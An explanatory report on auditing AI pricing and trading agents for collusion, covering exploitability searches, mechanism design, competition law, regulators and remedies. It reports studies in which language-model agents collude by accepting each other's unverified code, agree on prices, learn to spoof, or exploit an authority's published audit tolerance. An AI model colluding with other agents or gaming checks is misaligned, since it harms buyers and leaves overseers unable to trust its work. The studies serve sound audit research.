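Naboulsi measured how much of a strategy's exploitability a trained opponent misses in auctions where two bidders compete for a company. Neither bidder knows the company's value, but each has one or more noisy estimates of it. In small versions of these auctions, a computer can calculate exploitability exactly. Naboulsi took a near-equilibrium strategy, mixed in random bidding to weaken it by a known amount, froze it and trained an opponent against it. Purely random bidding scores about 1 on the exploitability scale used.

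| Estimates per bidder | True exploitability | Search result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.184 | 0.157 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

The search measures large weaknesses well but misses much of the small ones, and it misses more when bidders have more estimates. With eight estimates per bidder, the auction has about 6 × 10^14 possible histories, too many for an exact calculation. In that auction, the search found a gain of 0.071 against a bidder that ignored the winner's curse (the highest bidder has usually overestimated the value) and no gain against the trained policies. Naboulsi interprets the latter result as an exploitability below about 0.04. But the exact checks on this auction cover at most three estimates per bidder, and at three the search was reliable only down to about 0.10.

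An auditor can use the same trick as a positive control, by making the audited agent act at random in a known share of its decisions and checking that the search finds a way to exploit this. Random mistakes are easy to exploit, so the auditor should also plant a weakness that takes several correct moves to reach. For example, a pricing agent might be exploitable only after its rival has charged five particular prices in a row. With 15 prices to choose from, random experimentation produces that sequence once in about 760,000 attempts, so 50,000 attempts would have about a 6% chance of finding it.

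Using several search methods helps. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains two opponents with different reinforcement-learning algorithms, adds a third that looks only one step ahead, and keeps the largest gain. The largest of three noisy results tends to overstate the true gain, so it makes sense to score the winner again on fresh runs. With tabular agents, no search is needed because the auditor can calculate the best response exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this and found profitable ways to undercut sellers that had passed the usual price-cut test.

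A search also covers only the moves the auditor allows. In Tran and Yu's experiment, a line of text giving a "reference price" determined the prices that most of the trained agents set. A search in which the opponent can only set prices would never find this.

Even a truly low exploitability is not evidence of competition. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), a study of agents for a seven-player board game, notes that weak players can be hard to exploit if they all follow agreed moves and unite against anyone who deviates. A cartel that punishes price cuts is hard to exploit for the same reason, so the auditor still has to compare the agents' prices with competitive prices.

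### A table of strategies

The strategy that best exploits one agent may do badly against everyone else, in which case few firms would use it. An auditor can use empirical game-theoretic analysis to study which of several strategies firms would choose. The auditor simulates every pairing of strategies, tabulates the average profits and finds the Nash equilibria.

Suppose firms in the standard pricing game choose between two programs for a market that lasts 50 periods, but the firms don't know when it will end. The copier starts at $1.81 and then charges whatever its rival charged last. The undercutter always charges $1.62. The table gives the first firm's average profit per period.

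| First firm | Against a copier | Against an undercutter |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.328 | 0.278 |
| Undercutter | 0.281 | 0.279 |

A firm does better as a copier if its rival is a copier, and slightly better as an undercutter if its rival is an undercutter. The table therefore has one equilibrium in which both firms copy and prices are high, and another in which both undercut and prices are lower. In a third, each firm picks the copier about 2% of the time. An auditor who included only fixed-price programs would have missed the high-price equilibrium.

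The auditor next searches for a best response to an equilibrium, adds it to the table, and solves the table again, repeating these steps until the search finds no further gain. If the auditor starts from the undercutters, the best response to $1.62 is $1.54, the best response to that is $1.50, and prices keep falling towards the Nash price of $1.47.

The search gives a different result when it starts from the copiers. A firm that always charges $1.93 gives up some profit in the first period, but the copier then follows it up to the monopoly price, and the firm averages 0.336 instead of 0.328, so two copiers are no longer in equilibrium. Two firms that always charge $1.93 are not in equilibrium either, because an undercutter would earn 0.411 against one of them. The larger table still has an equilibrium with high profits, in which each firm picks the copier 58% of the time, the $1.93 program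 38% and the undercutter 4%, and earns 0.330 on average. The loop's result can therefore depend on the equilibrium the auditor starts from, so it makes sense to try several.

Policy-space response oracles is a common version of this loop. In one of Naboulsi's small auctions, it reached an exploitability of 0.005 in 44 seconds, while the best self-play methods took about 300 seconds and ended between 0.013 and 0.016. The version used there calculated each best response exactly, which is possible only in small games.

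### Pricing strategies that adapt during play

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, used such tables to test whether firms would choose collusive agents. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners in the standard pricing game and sorted the 1,000 resulting policies by how much each colluded with its training partner and how well it did against a best response. Each strategy combined one kind of policy with a learning rate, which set how fast the agent adapted to its new rival. The table included only games between sellers that had not trained together.

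With ten strategies and equal costs, the table had an equilibrium in which both sellers chose a policy that adapted quickly and colluded but could be exploited. Its profit index was about 0.70 after 10,000 rounds, or roughly three months if prices change every 15 minutes. Another equilibrium, with an index of about 0.50, mixed such policies with ones that held up better against a best response. Lower initial profit estimates led to less collusion. The researchers interpret these lower estimates as pessimism about the rival's willingness to cooperate.

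When one seller's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, collusion did not last. The low-cost seller did better with a more competitive policy. Collusion survived an even larger cost gap in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, but both sellers in those experiments used the same algorithm and settings. Luo and colleagues let each seller choose its own, which is closer to how firms would behave, although they assume each seller knows the other's cost.

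They also tested GPT-5 mini with four possible prices over 50 rounds. Without any history, the model mostly charged the competitive price. The two pure equilibria both came close to full collusion, and in both, the agents had seen a record of earlier play against a cooperative but hard-to-exploit opponent. An auditor who tests a language model without any history could therefore miss collusion that appears when the model is given one.

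Luo and colleagues did not add best responses to their tables and then solve the tables again, so a player could still gain by switching from these equilibria to a strategy outside the set. Their results include a likely example. Learners that favour prices whose payoff is still uncertain colluded more among themselves than Q-learners did, but a Q-learner with random starting estimates was a best response to most of them.

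The method also takes a lot of computation. Ten strategies make 55 pairings, and Luo and colleagues drew 40 sets of policies with 100 starting points each, for a total of about 220,000 simulated markets.

### Searching for a better rule

If agents behave badly under one market rule, changing the rule may fix the problem. Conitzer and Sandholm proposed in 2002 that a computer could search for the best rule, an approach called automated mechanism design. Their method lists every combination of values that participants could report and chooses an outcome and payments for each. It maximises an objective such as revenue while ensuring that nobody gains by lying or loses by taking part.

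Suppose a single buyer values an item at $4 or $10, equally often. The rule gives the item to a buyer who reports $10, and gives it with probability x to one who reports $4. The $4 buyer will pay at most 4x on average. The $10 buyer could lie and gain 10x − 4x = 6x, so the rule can charge it at most 10 − 6x. Expected revenue is

½ (4x) + ½ (10 − 6x) = 5 − x

The best choice is x = 0, which means selling only at $10.

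Larger problems quickly become unmanageable. With two items and ten possible values for each, every bidder has 100 possible reports, and five bidders produce ten billion combinations. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) add in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* that the solution may be a huge table of numbers that nobody can interpret.

In 2019 Dütting and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network called RegretNet, which takes bids and produces an allocation and payments. Here a bidder's regret Rᵢ is the most it could gain on average by misreporting its value when the others are truthful. Training minimises

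−(expected revenue) + Σ λᵢ Rᵢ + (ρ/2) Σ Rᵢ²

where λᵢ and ρ set the size of the penalty, and λᵢ grows for as long as bidder i can still gain by lying. If the penalty works, the network ends up with high revenue and almost no reason to lie.

To calculate Rᵢ, the program must find the best misreport, which is the same problem as finding the best response to a frozen agent. It starts from random misreports and improves each in small steps. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) repeated this search more carefully for three published networks. The table covers auctions with three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder.

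| Network | Regret under its original settings | Regret in the new search | Revenue from truthful bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretNet's original check for profitable lies used 1,000 starting points and 2,000 steps, while RegretFormer's used a single starting point. RegretFormer appears to raise the most revenue, but only if bidders are truthful, and they have good reason to lie. ALGnet's original estimate of the gain from lying was lower than the gain from lying about only one item, so the search had clearly missed a more profitable lie. You et al. therefore find the best lie for each item separately and start the full search from those lies. With five bidders and ten items, this took 1.2 hours, compared with 217 hours for a random search of similar accuracy.

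### Language models that write market rules

Liu and colleagues have a language model write the rule as a short program that people can read. They automatically score each program, then show the model some earlier programs and prompt it to write a new one. For a single-item auction, the model writes only the part that picks the winner. Fixed code then sets the winner's price at the level above which any bid from that bidder would win, which makes the rule strategy-proof. The code also calculates average revenue from 10,000 sets of truthful bids.

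With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this process found Myerson's formula for the revenue-maximising auction after about 200 attempts. The formula ranks bidders by v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where v is the bidder's value, F(v) is the probability of a value below v, and f(v) is the density at v. Newer models produced it in one or two attempts, but they appeared to recall it from Myerson's work, and recall would not help with an unsolved problem.

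In *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design*, Thach, Liu and colleagues (2025) evolve rules for placing facilities such as clinics when residents may lie about where they live to bring one closer. A rule's score is the average distance to the nearest facility, plus a penalty of 1 if the best lie in a sample gains too much. They concede that a finite sample can show only approximate strategy-proofness. A search that compares thousands of rules will also tend to select those whose profitable lies happen to be missing from the sample.

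### Rules that work only for ideal bidders

Even if a perfect check finds no profitable lies, learning agents may not bid truthfully. Liu and colleagues' auctions are strategy-proof by construction, but Liu and colleagues calculate revenue by assuming truthful bids. In the two-bidder examples described earlier, a search that assumes ideal bidders would rate first-price and second-price auctions equally. But the second-price auction earns the seller far more than the first-price auction with Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners, and far less with Kolumbus and Nisan's no-regret learners. The best rule can depend on how the agents learn, and even on how the interface describes the rule to them.

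### Retraining the agents under each rule

The alternative is a nested search, in which an outer loop proposes a rule, an inner loop lets the agents adapt to it, and the outer loop scores the result. Rawat's 1,024 auction simulations were a simple version of this, with a fixed list of rules and agents that learned from scratch under each combination of settings.

In *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design*, Ho, Niu and colleagues (2026) use the outer loop to adjust a neural network that allocates items in auctions where winners pay their own bids. After each adjustment, the program recalculates the bidders' equilibrium, then solves a second game in which every bidder also cares very slightly about the seller's revenue. It uses the shift in bids between the two games to work out how to change the allocation rule to raise revenue.

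In three small two-bidder auctions, the resulting rules earned 96–97% as much as the best available truthful rules (0.404 compared with 0.417 in the simplest case). A first-price auction with a minimum bid of 0.50 would also earn 0.417 in that case, so the shortfall is due to the search rather than the payment rule.

Instability arises mainly because a rule can have several equilibria, so a small change to the rule can move the bidders to a very different one. Ho and colleagues start from an ordinary first-price auction, change the rule in small steps, and begin each new calculation from the previous bids. This keeps the bidders near one equilibrium as it moves, but agents trained from scratch under the final rule may settle elsewhere. *DIML* (2026), which tries to reconstruct unknown market rules from agents' behaviour, identifies a similar gap in earlier work that infers rules from equilibrium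 and ignores how agents learn.

In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) searched over rules for a simulated prediction market with strong agents, weak agents and slow traders. A score based mainly on price accuracy rose from 2.62 to 4.69 when they designed the market's functions together instead of each for its own goal. The gain came largely from collecting orders and executing them together at one price. With simulated agents, this changed the slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 to a profit of 9.2. When Claude models supplied the agents' beliefs, the overall score still rose, but the slow traders ended up slightly worse off. A rule chosen to protect slow traders from one kind of agent may therefore fail to protect them from another.

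Chen and colleagues recorded the Claude models' beliefs once and replayed them under every rule. This avoids querying the models again for each rule and makes the comparison fairer, because random differences between the models' answers cannot affect it. But it also means the models could not adapt to a new rule.

Full retraining takes much longer. At three to four hours per run, as for Tran and Yu's small language model, testing 100 rules with nine runs each would take about four months on one graphics processor. The results would also be noisy. Even if four in nine runs produced enforced high prices under every rule, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of the 100 rules produced no enforced high prices in its nine runs, and the search would select that rule.

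Screening rules with fast scripted or tabular agents, and retraining the real agents only for a few finalists, takes less computing time. Five finalists with 59 fresh runs each, the number calculated earlier for a 5% fault rate, would take about 1,000 hours. The auditor should then run the search for exploiting strategies on the newly trained agents, because a new rule may create new weaknesses.

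## From test result to verdict: deployment, law and remedies

Auditors should claim no more than their tests support, which is usually much less than "this agent does not collude". Whoever receives their verdict must then work out whether it still holds once the agent is deployed, whether the behaviour breaks any law, and which remedy fits.

### The form of a verdict

Suppose an auditor tests a language-model pricing agent in the two-firm game from the opening example. The agent charges $1.81 when paired with a copy of itself. The auditor wants to know whether it punishes price cuts, and records the following (the results are invented).

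| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Enforcement of high prices |
| Agent | Model version, full prompt, reasoning limit and saved notes |
| Market | Two firms, unit cost of $1, constant demand |
| Partner | A copy of the agent |
| Test | One forced 10% price cut in each of 40 sessions |
| Result | The agent lowered its price by 0.02 per unit of the cut, give or take 0.06; a competitor would have lowered it by 0.43 |
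| Controls | 1.00 for a scripted price-matcher, 0 when nothing changed |
| Error rate | The agent could still punish cuts in up to 7% of sessions |
| Not tested | Larger or longer cuts, other partners, three or more firms |
| Reopen if | The model, prompt, memory or partners change, or logs show situations unlike those tested |

The 7% limit is calculated in the same way as the earlier limit for nine clean training runs, and it assumes that the test detects every punishment. If the test had detected only 80% of the positive controls, the limit would rise to 9%.

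### When the tests disagree

The auditor then runs two more tests on the same agent. As in the opening example, the profit index is 0.92 and regret is about 4 cents per potential customer. Both are high, but the agent doesn't punish.

High regret is consistent with collusion but doesn't prove it, so the forced cut is more informative. A rival could undercut this agent briefly without any retaliation, so the threat of retaliation against such cuts can't be what keeps the price at $1.81. The auditor could write:

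*The agent's prices cost buyers about 30 cents per potential customer per period, compared with competitive prices. The agent did not respond to brief 10% price cuts. It gives up profit that a competing seller would take. The cause is probably its pricing rule or its training. The audit did not examine whether the two firms agreed on that rule.*

The last sentence is there because an agreement between people could produce exactly these results. If two managers who trust each other agree to add 81 cents to cost, their agents don't need to punish anyone. No test of the agents alone can rule this out, so an investigator would have to find out who chose the markup and whether the firms were in contact.

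The auditor can narrow down the other explanations by changing the currency scale, which would expose a fixed markup. If the agent adjusts to the new scale, the auditor could retrain it with more experimentation, where possible, to check whether it had failed to learn.

This verdict gives the developer enough reason to fix the agent and gives a competition authority reason to ask for documents, but it doesn't prove a cartel.

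### Does the verdict survive deployment?

Developers change models and prompts often, and even a small change can alter an agent's prices. If each monthly update has a 2% chance of introducing a fault, the chance of at least one fault within a year is about 22%.

Repeating the whole audit every month may cost too much. The auditor can instead save a set of market states from the original audit, including the agent's notes, and start each new version from them. A clear change in the new version's prices or responses would justify a full audit. EU rules for algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, similarly require investment firms to test a system before any substantial update and to review it every year.

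An agent's memory can also keep a behaviour going after its cause has gone. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of language models that checked each other's work on computer code. A rule required them to accept a partner's work only after seeing its complete log, but their messages could hold only 200 characters and no log was that short, so they could obey only by rejecting the work. However, a correct judgement earned 10 points, so accepting usually raised their score. Once both agents in a pair had accepted in two episodes, Cahyono saved their history and restarted the pair from that point several times, changing one thing each time. The table shows how often both agents went on accepting unverified work.

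| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
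| Both memories erased, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When there were no rewards, replacing one agent ended joint acceptance only because the newcomer always refused. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56–99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When rewards continued, collusion often formed again, even with a newcomer built on a different model (in 69 of 90 runs). Deleting only part of the agents' memory usually failed to stop it. Collusion stopped at once when Cahyono removed its original cause by telling the agents that complete logs could now get through. The agents then read the logs and rejected nearly all of the faulty work.

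The penalty results are weaker evidence about the effect of fines than they seem. The ten-point penalty roughly cancelled the reward for accepting correct work, so the agents had little to gain by changing.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to markets. Cahyono accepts that the agents' rule-breaking was a sensible response to an impossible rule. Cahyono also tried a pricing game and a double auction, but fresh agents didn't start out competing in either, so the tests couldn't distinguish lasting collusion from inertia. Collusion between Q-learners in the standard pricing game was less persistent, since it mostly broke down when they met new partners.

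Cahyono summarises work by Keppo and colleagues (2026) on collusion between different models. Collusion between language models persisted when they differed in size, but not when a language model faced a Q-learner. Adding sellers reduced collusion, though not steadily. Keppo and colleagues did not replace a seller partway through a run.

An agent with memory can build up habits over months of deployment, and an auditor who tests only fresh copies could miss them. Some tests should therefore start from real histories, and the verdict should record what was in the agent's memory during the tests.

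### What competition law asks for

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Rivals may watch each other and charge the same high price as long as each decides alone. Courts therefore look for evidence of an agreement beyond the matching prices, such as messages between the firms or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting independently.

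The tests for collusion fit this standard poorly. A forced price cut can show that an agent punishes undercutting, but retaliation that two agents learned separately is not an agreement. High regret seems more useful because it measures how far a seller acted against its immediate interest. However, poor training can also cause high regret, so it is much weaker evidence of an agreement than similar conduct by an experienced manager would be.

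Messages between agents fit the legal concept of agreement better. If firms' agents agreed on prices in a real market, as some did in the auction experiment described earlier, a court would have to decide whether the firms had also agreed. Even an offer that nobody accepts could lead to legal action, because the US Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over invitations to collude. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) note in *Institutional AI* that people can use algorithms to coordinate and that algorithms can also coordinate by themselves, which blurs the line between parallel conduct and agreement.

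Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union goes somewhat further by also covering "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a formal agreement. The UK's Competition Act 1998 uses the same categories. Both laws still require some contact between the firms, and both let each firm adapt to its rivals' prices. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also state that a firm cannot escape liability just because an algorithm set its prices. However, learned retaliation without any contact between the firms would probably still not be an infringement.

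Recent US state laws mostly target shared software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. It bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and bans coercing others to adopt its recommended prices. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates rents among them. A pricing agent that two sellers both buy could meet California's definition, but agents that the sellers trained separately probably would not, even if they behaved identically. An audit report should therefore record who supplied each agent and what data the agent used.

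### Intent and spoofing

The US Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. In 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, issued guidance that reckless trading does not meet this definition. But Byrd's Q-learner learned to spoof although its reward had no term for spoofing, so it's hard to say who intended it.

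An investigator could look for intent in the people who built or ran the agent. A developer who saw the order sequences in a test report and released the agent anyway is easier to hold responsible than one who never tested it. This gives cautious firms a reason to test, but unless the law also requires testing, it encourages careless firms to avoid it.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation suits learned agents better than US spoofing law does because regulators don't have to prove intent. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU. An auditor can supply evidence of a misleading effect by rerunning the market without the suspect orders. In a US spoofing case, the same evidence would not show why the trader placed the orders.

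### Regulators in late 2026

US and UK financial regulators are watching trading agents but have mostly not yet written rules for them. The CFTC announced a series of public roundtables on new financial technologies and held the first on 28 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026), one session was to consider which CFTC requirements might apply when an agent trades on someone's behalf, but the agenda announced no regulatory decision. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026), CFTC chairman Michael Selig asked at the forum who is accountable for what trading software does. He promised a "grounded" approach and invited the industry's views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

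In *Principals and Agents*, a speech on 11 November 2026 (Bank of England, 2026), Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He had raised similar concerns in 2024, when he said that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in June 2026 that existing frameworks did not anticipate autonomous agents and that having a human check every action was unlikely to be realistic (quoted in FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*).

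The Bank is also concerned about herding, which the four tests do not cover. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes plans to simulate it, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee's November assessment looked at agents responding to similar information. A thousand copies of an agent that passes all four tests could still all sell at once.

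### Instructions and enforced sanctions

The easiest remedy for collusion is to tell the agents not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this with enforced sanctions in a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. Two firms run by language models sold two products, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply. They ran each condition 90 times, with three models in six pairings.

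In one condition, the prompt contained a ban on collusion and on dividing the market. In another, a program checked the firms' quantities every round for signs of coordination. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally a suspension. The firms saw their current status before each decision. The collusion tier runs from 0 to 4 and rises as each firm specialises in one product and each product comes to have one dominant seller.

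| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in the most severe tier | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Mean total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had little effect on average, but its effect varied by model. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six pairings but needed constant use, with 427 fines over the 90 runs.

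These results show that sanctions change what firms do, but not that buyers pay less. The program fined firms partly for specialisation and concentration, which the tier also measures. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that sales in the earlier experiment they copied often settled at about 80 units for the low-cost firm and 5 for its rival. We can use that experiment's demand and costs to compare this split with the splits expected under competition and under a cartel.

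| Sales of one product (low-cost firm / rival) | Price | Joint profit | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 / 26.7, Nash equilibrium | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| 80 / 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |
| 60 / 0, cartel | 70.0 | 1,800 | 4 |

The 80/5 split falls in the most severe tier even though buyers pay less than in the Nash equilibrium. Total profits are also inconclusive, because firms without any rule probably earned less than competing firms would have. Their average total equals fewer than 28 rounds of Nash profit, and their runs were probably longer than that, since they could see up to 30 rounds of history. Before adopting such sanctions, a marketplace should check that they lower prices.

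### Audits by a learning authority

According to *Institutional AI*, for a sanction to deter a profit-seeking agent from colluding, the chance of triggering it multiplied by the loss it causes must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. In *Detecting Algorithmic Collusion by Algorithms*, An, Xu and Zhu (2025) let an authority learn when to impose sanctions.

Their market has two Q-learning firms that choose quantities. The price is 2 minus total output, and a unit costs 1 on average. The authority, also a Q-learner, sees the quantities, pays 0.05 for each audit, and receives a reward if the audit finds collusion. An audit reveals the firms' true costs, and a colluding firm pays a penalty of 0.05. Full collusion would add only about 0.014 per period to each firm's profit, so by the condition above a 28% chance of an audit would be enough to deter it.

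The table gives average prices once learning settled. The competitive price averages 1.333 in both rows.

| Firms' costs | No authority | Reward equals audit cost | Reward is twice the cost | Reward is four times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.452 | 1.319 | 1.332 | 1.332 |
| Random | 1.368 | 1.338 | 1.301 | 1.301 |

With fixed costs, the authority brought prices down to about the competitive level whatever its reward. With random costs, the lowest reward brought the price most of the way down to that level, but An and colleagues count it as a failure because output stayed just below the competitive level.

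The higher rewards caused a different problem by leading high-cost firms to produce well above their competitive quantity. Honest high-cost firms and colluding low-cost firms both produce little, so the authority learned to audit low output, and honest high-cost firms raised theirs to avoid suspicion. Profits ended up 6–7% below the competitive level, and buyers gained partly because of this extra output.

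Firms also learned how much the authority would tolerate. When it ignored any output above 10/11 of the competitive quantity, firms with fixed costs settled close to that limit. The price was then about 1.40, so buyers lost more than half the benefit of auditing. An authority that publishes a tolerance should expect agents to use all of it.

An and colleagues also tested the authority with a forced deviation, making one firm cut its output in a single period. The probability of an audit jumped above 75%. This test is a useful check for any automated monitor, and regulators may soon need it. Selig said in October 2026 that the CFTC was building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

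The main weakness for practical use is that each audit reveals the firms' true costs, which real investigators have to estimate.

### Requiring particular algorithms

A regulator could instead allow only algorithms with certain properties, such as low calibrated regret, which Hartline and colleagues' test can check from a seller's logs. The evidence for this remedy is mostly mathematical proof, which is precise but depends on its assumptions. Nisan and Zerah's guarantee of near-competitive prices holds only if every seller uses a suitable algorithm. Cahyono cites work by Collina and colleagues (2025) in which a single no-regret participant can break up algorithmic collusion. But an earlier proof, which Collina co-wrote, shows that a seller can keep prices high against a no-regret rival. Whether it helps to require one seller to use such an algorithm may therefore depend on what the others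 do.

The requirement also suits short learning algorithms better than prompted language models, because a developer can prove that a short learning algorithm has low regret. Nobody can prove this for a prompted language model, so the regulator would have to keep checking the model's logs.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

A remedy that works on a learned threat may not work on a fixed markup. Fines, for example, are unlikely to change the markup of a frozen agent, because it no longer learns from its profits, though they may still push its owner to replace it.

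| Cause found | Remedy to try first | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed markup or over-pruning | Retrain with varied partners and more experimentation | Profit index after a change of scale |
| Learned retaliation | Change the training partners or the objective; impose sanctions if it persists | Forced cuts of several sizes, with old and new partners |
| Wording of the prompt | Rewrite the prompt | Several paraphrases, and actions as well as written plans |
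| Price-fixing messages | Close the channel, keep the logs and erase the agents' whole memory of the exchange | Prices from saved histories, with and without the memory |
| Spoofing | Penalise the full sequence of orders, which deterred it in a simple model | Replays, and a detector that played no part in training |
| Misread auction rule | Describe the rule more clearly | Bids when only the payment rule changes |
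| The market rule itself | Redesign the rule | Agents retrained under the new rule |

A developer can apply most of these remedies, but only the marketplace can redesign its rule or sanction every seller. An outside regulator may be unable to establish the cause. It can still order a remedy that doesn't depend on the cause, such as a limit on prices, but it must then estimate the firms' costs.

After any fix, the auditor should rerun the test that found the problem and add one the developer has not seen. An agent retrained until it passes a test with a known 10% price cut may have learned to handle only cuts of that size.
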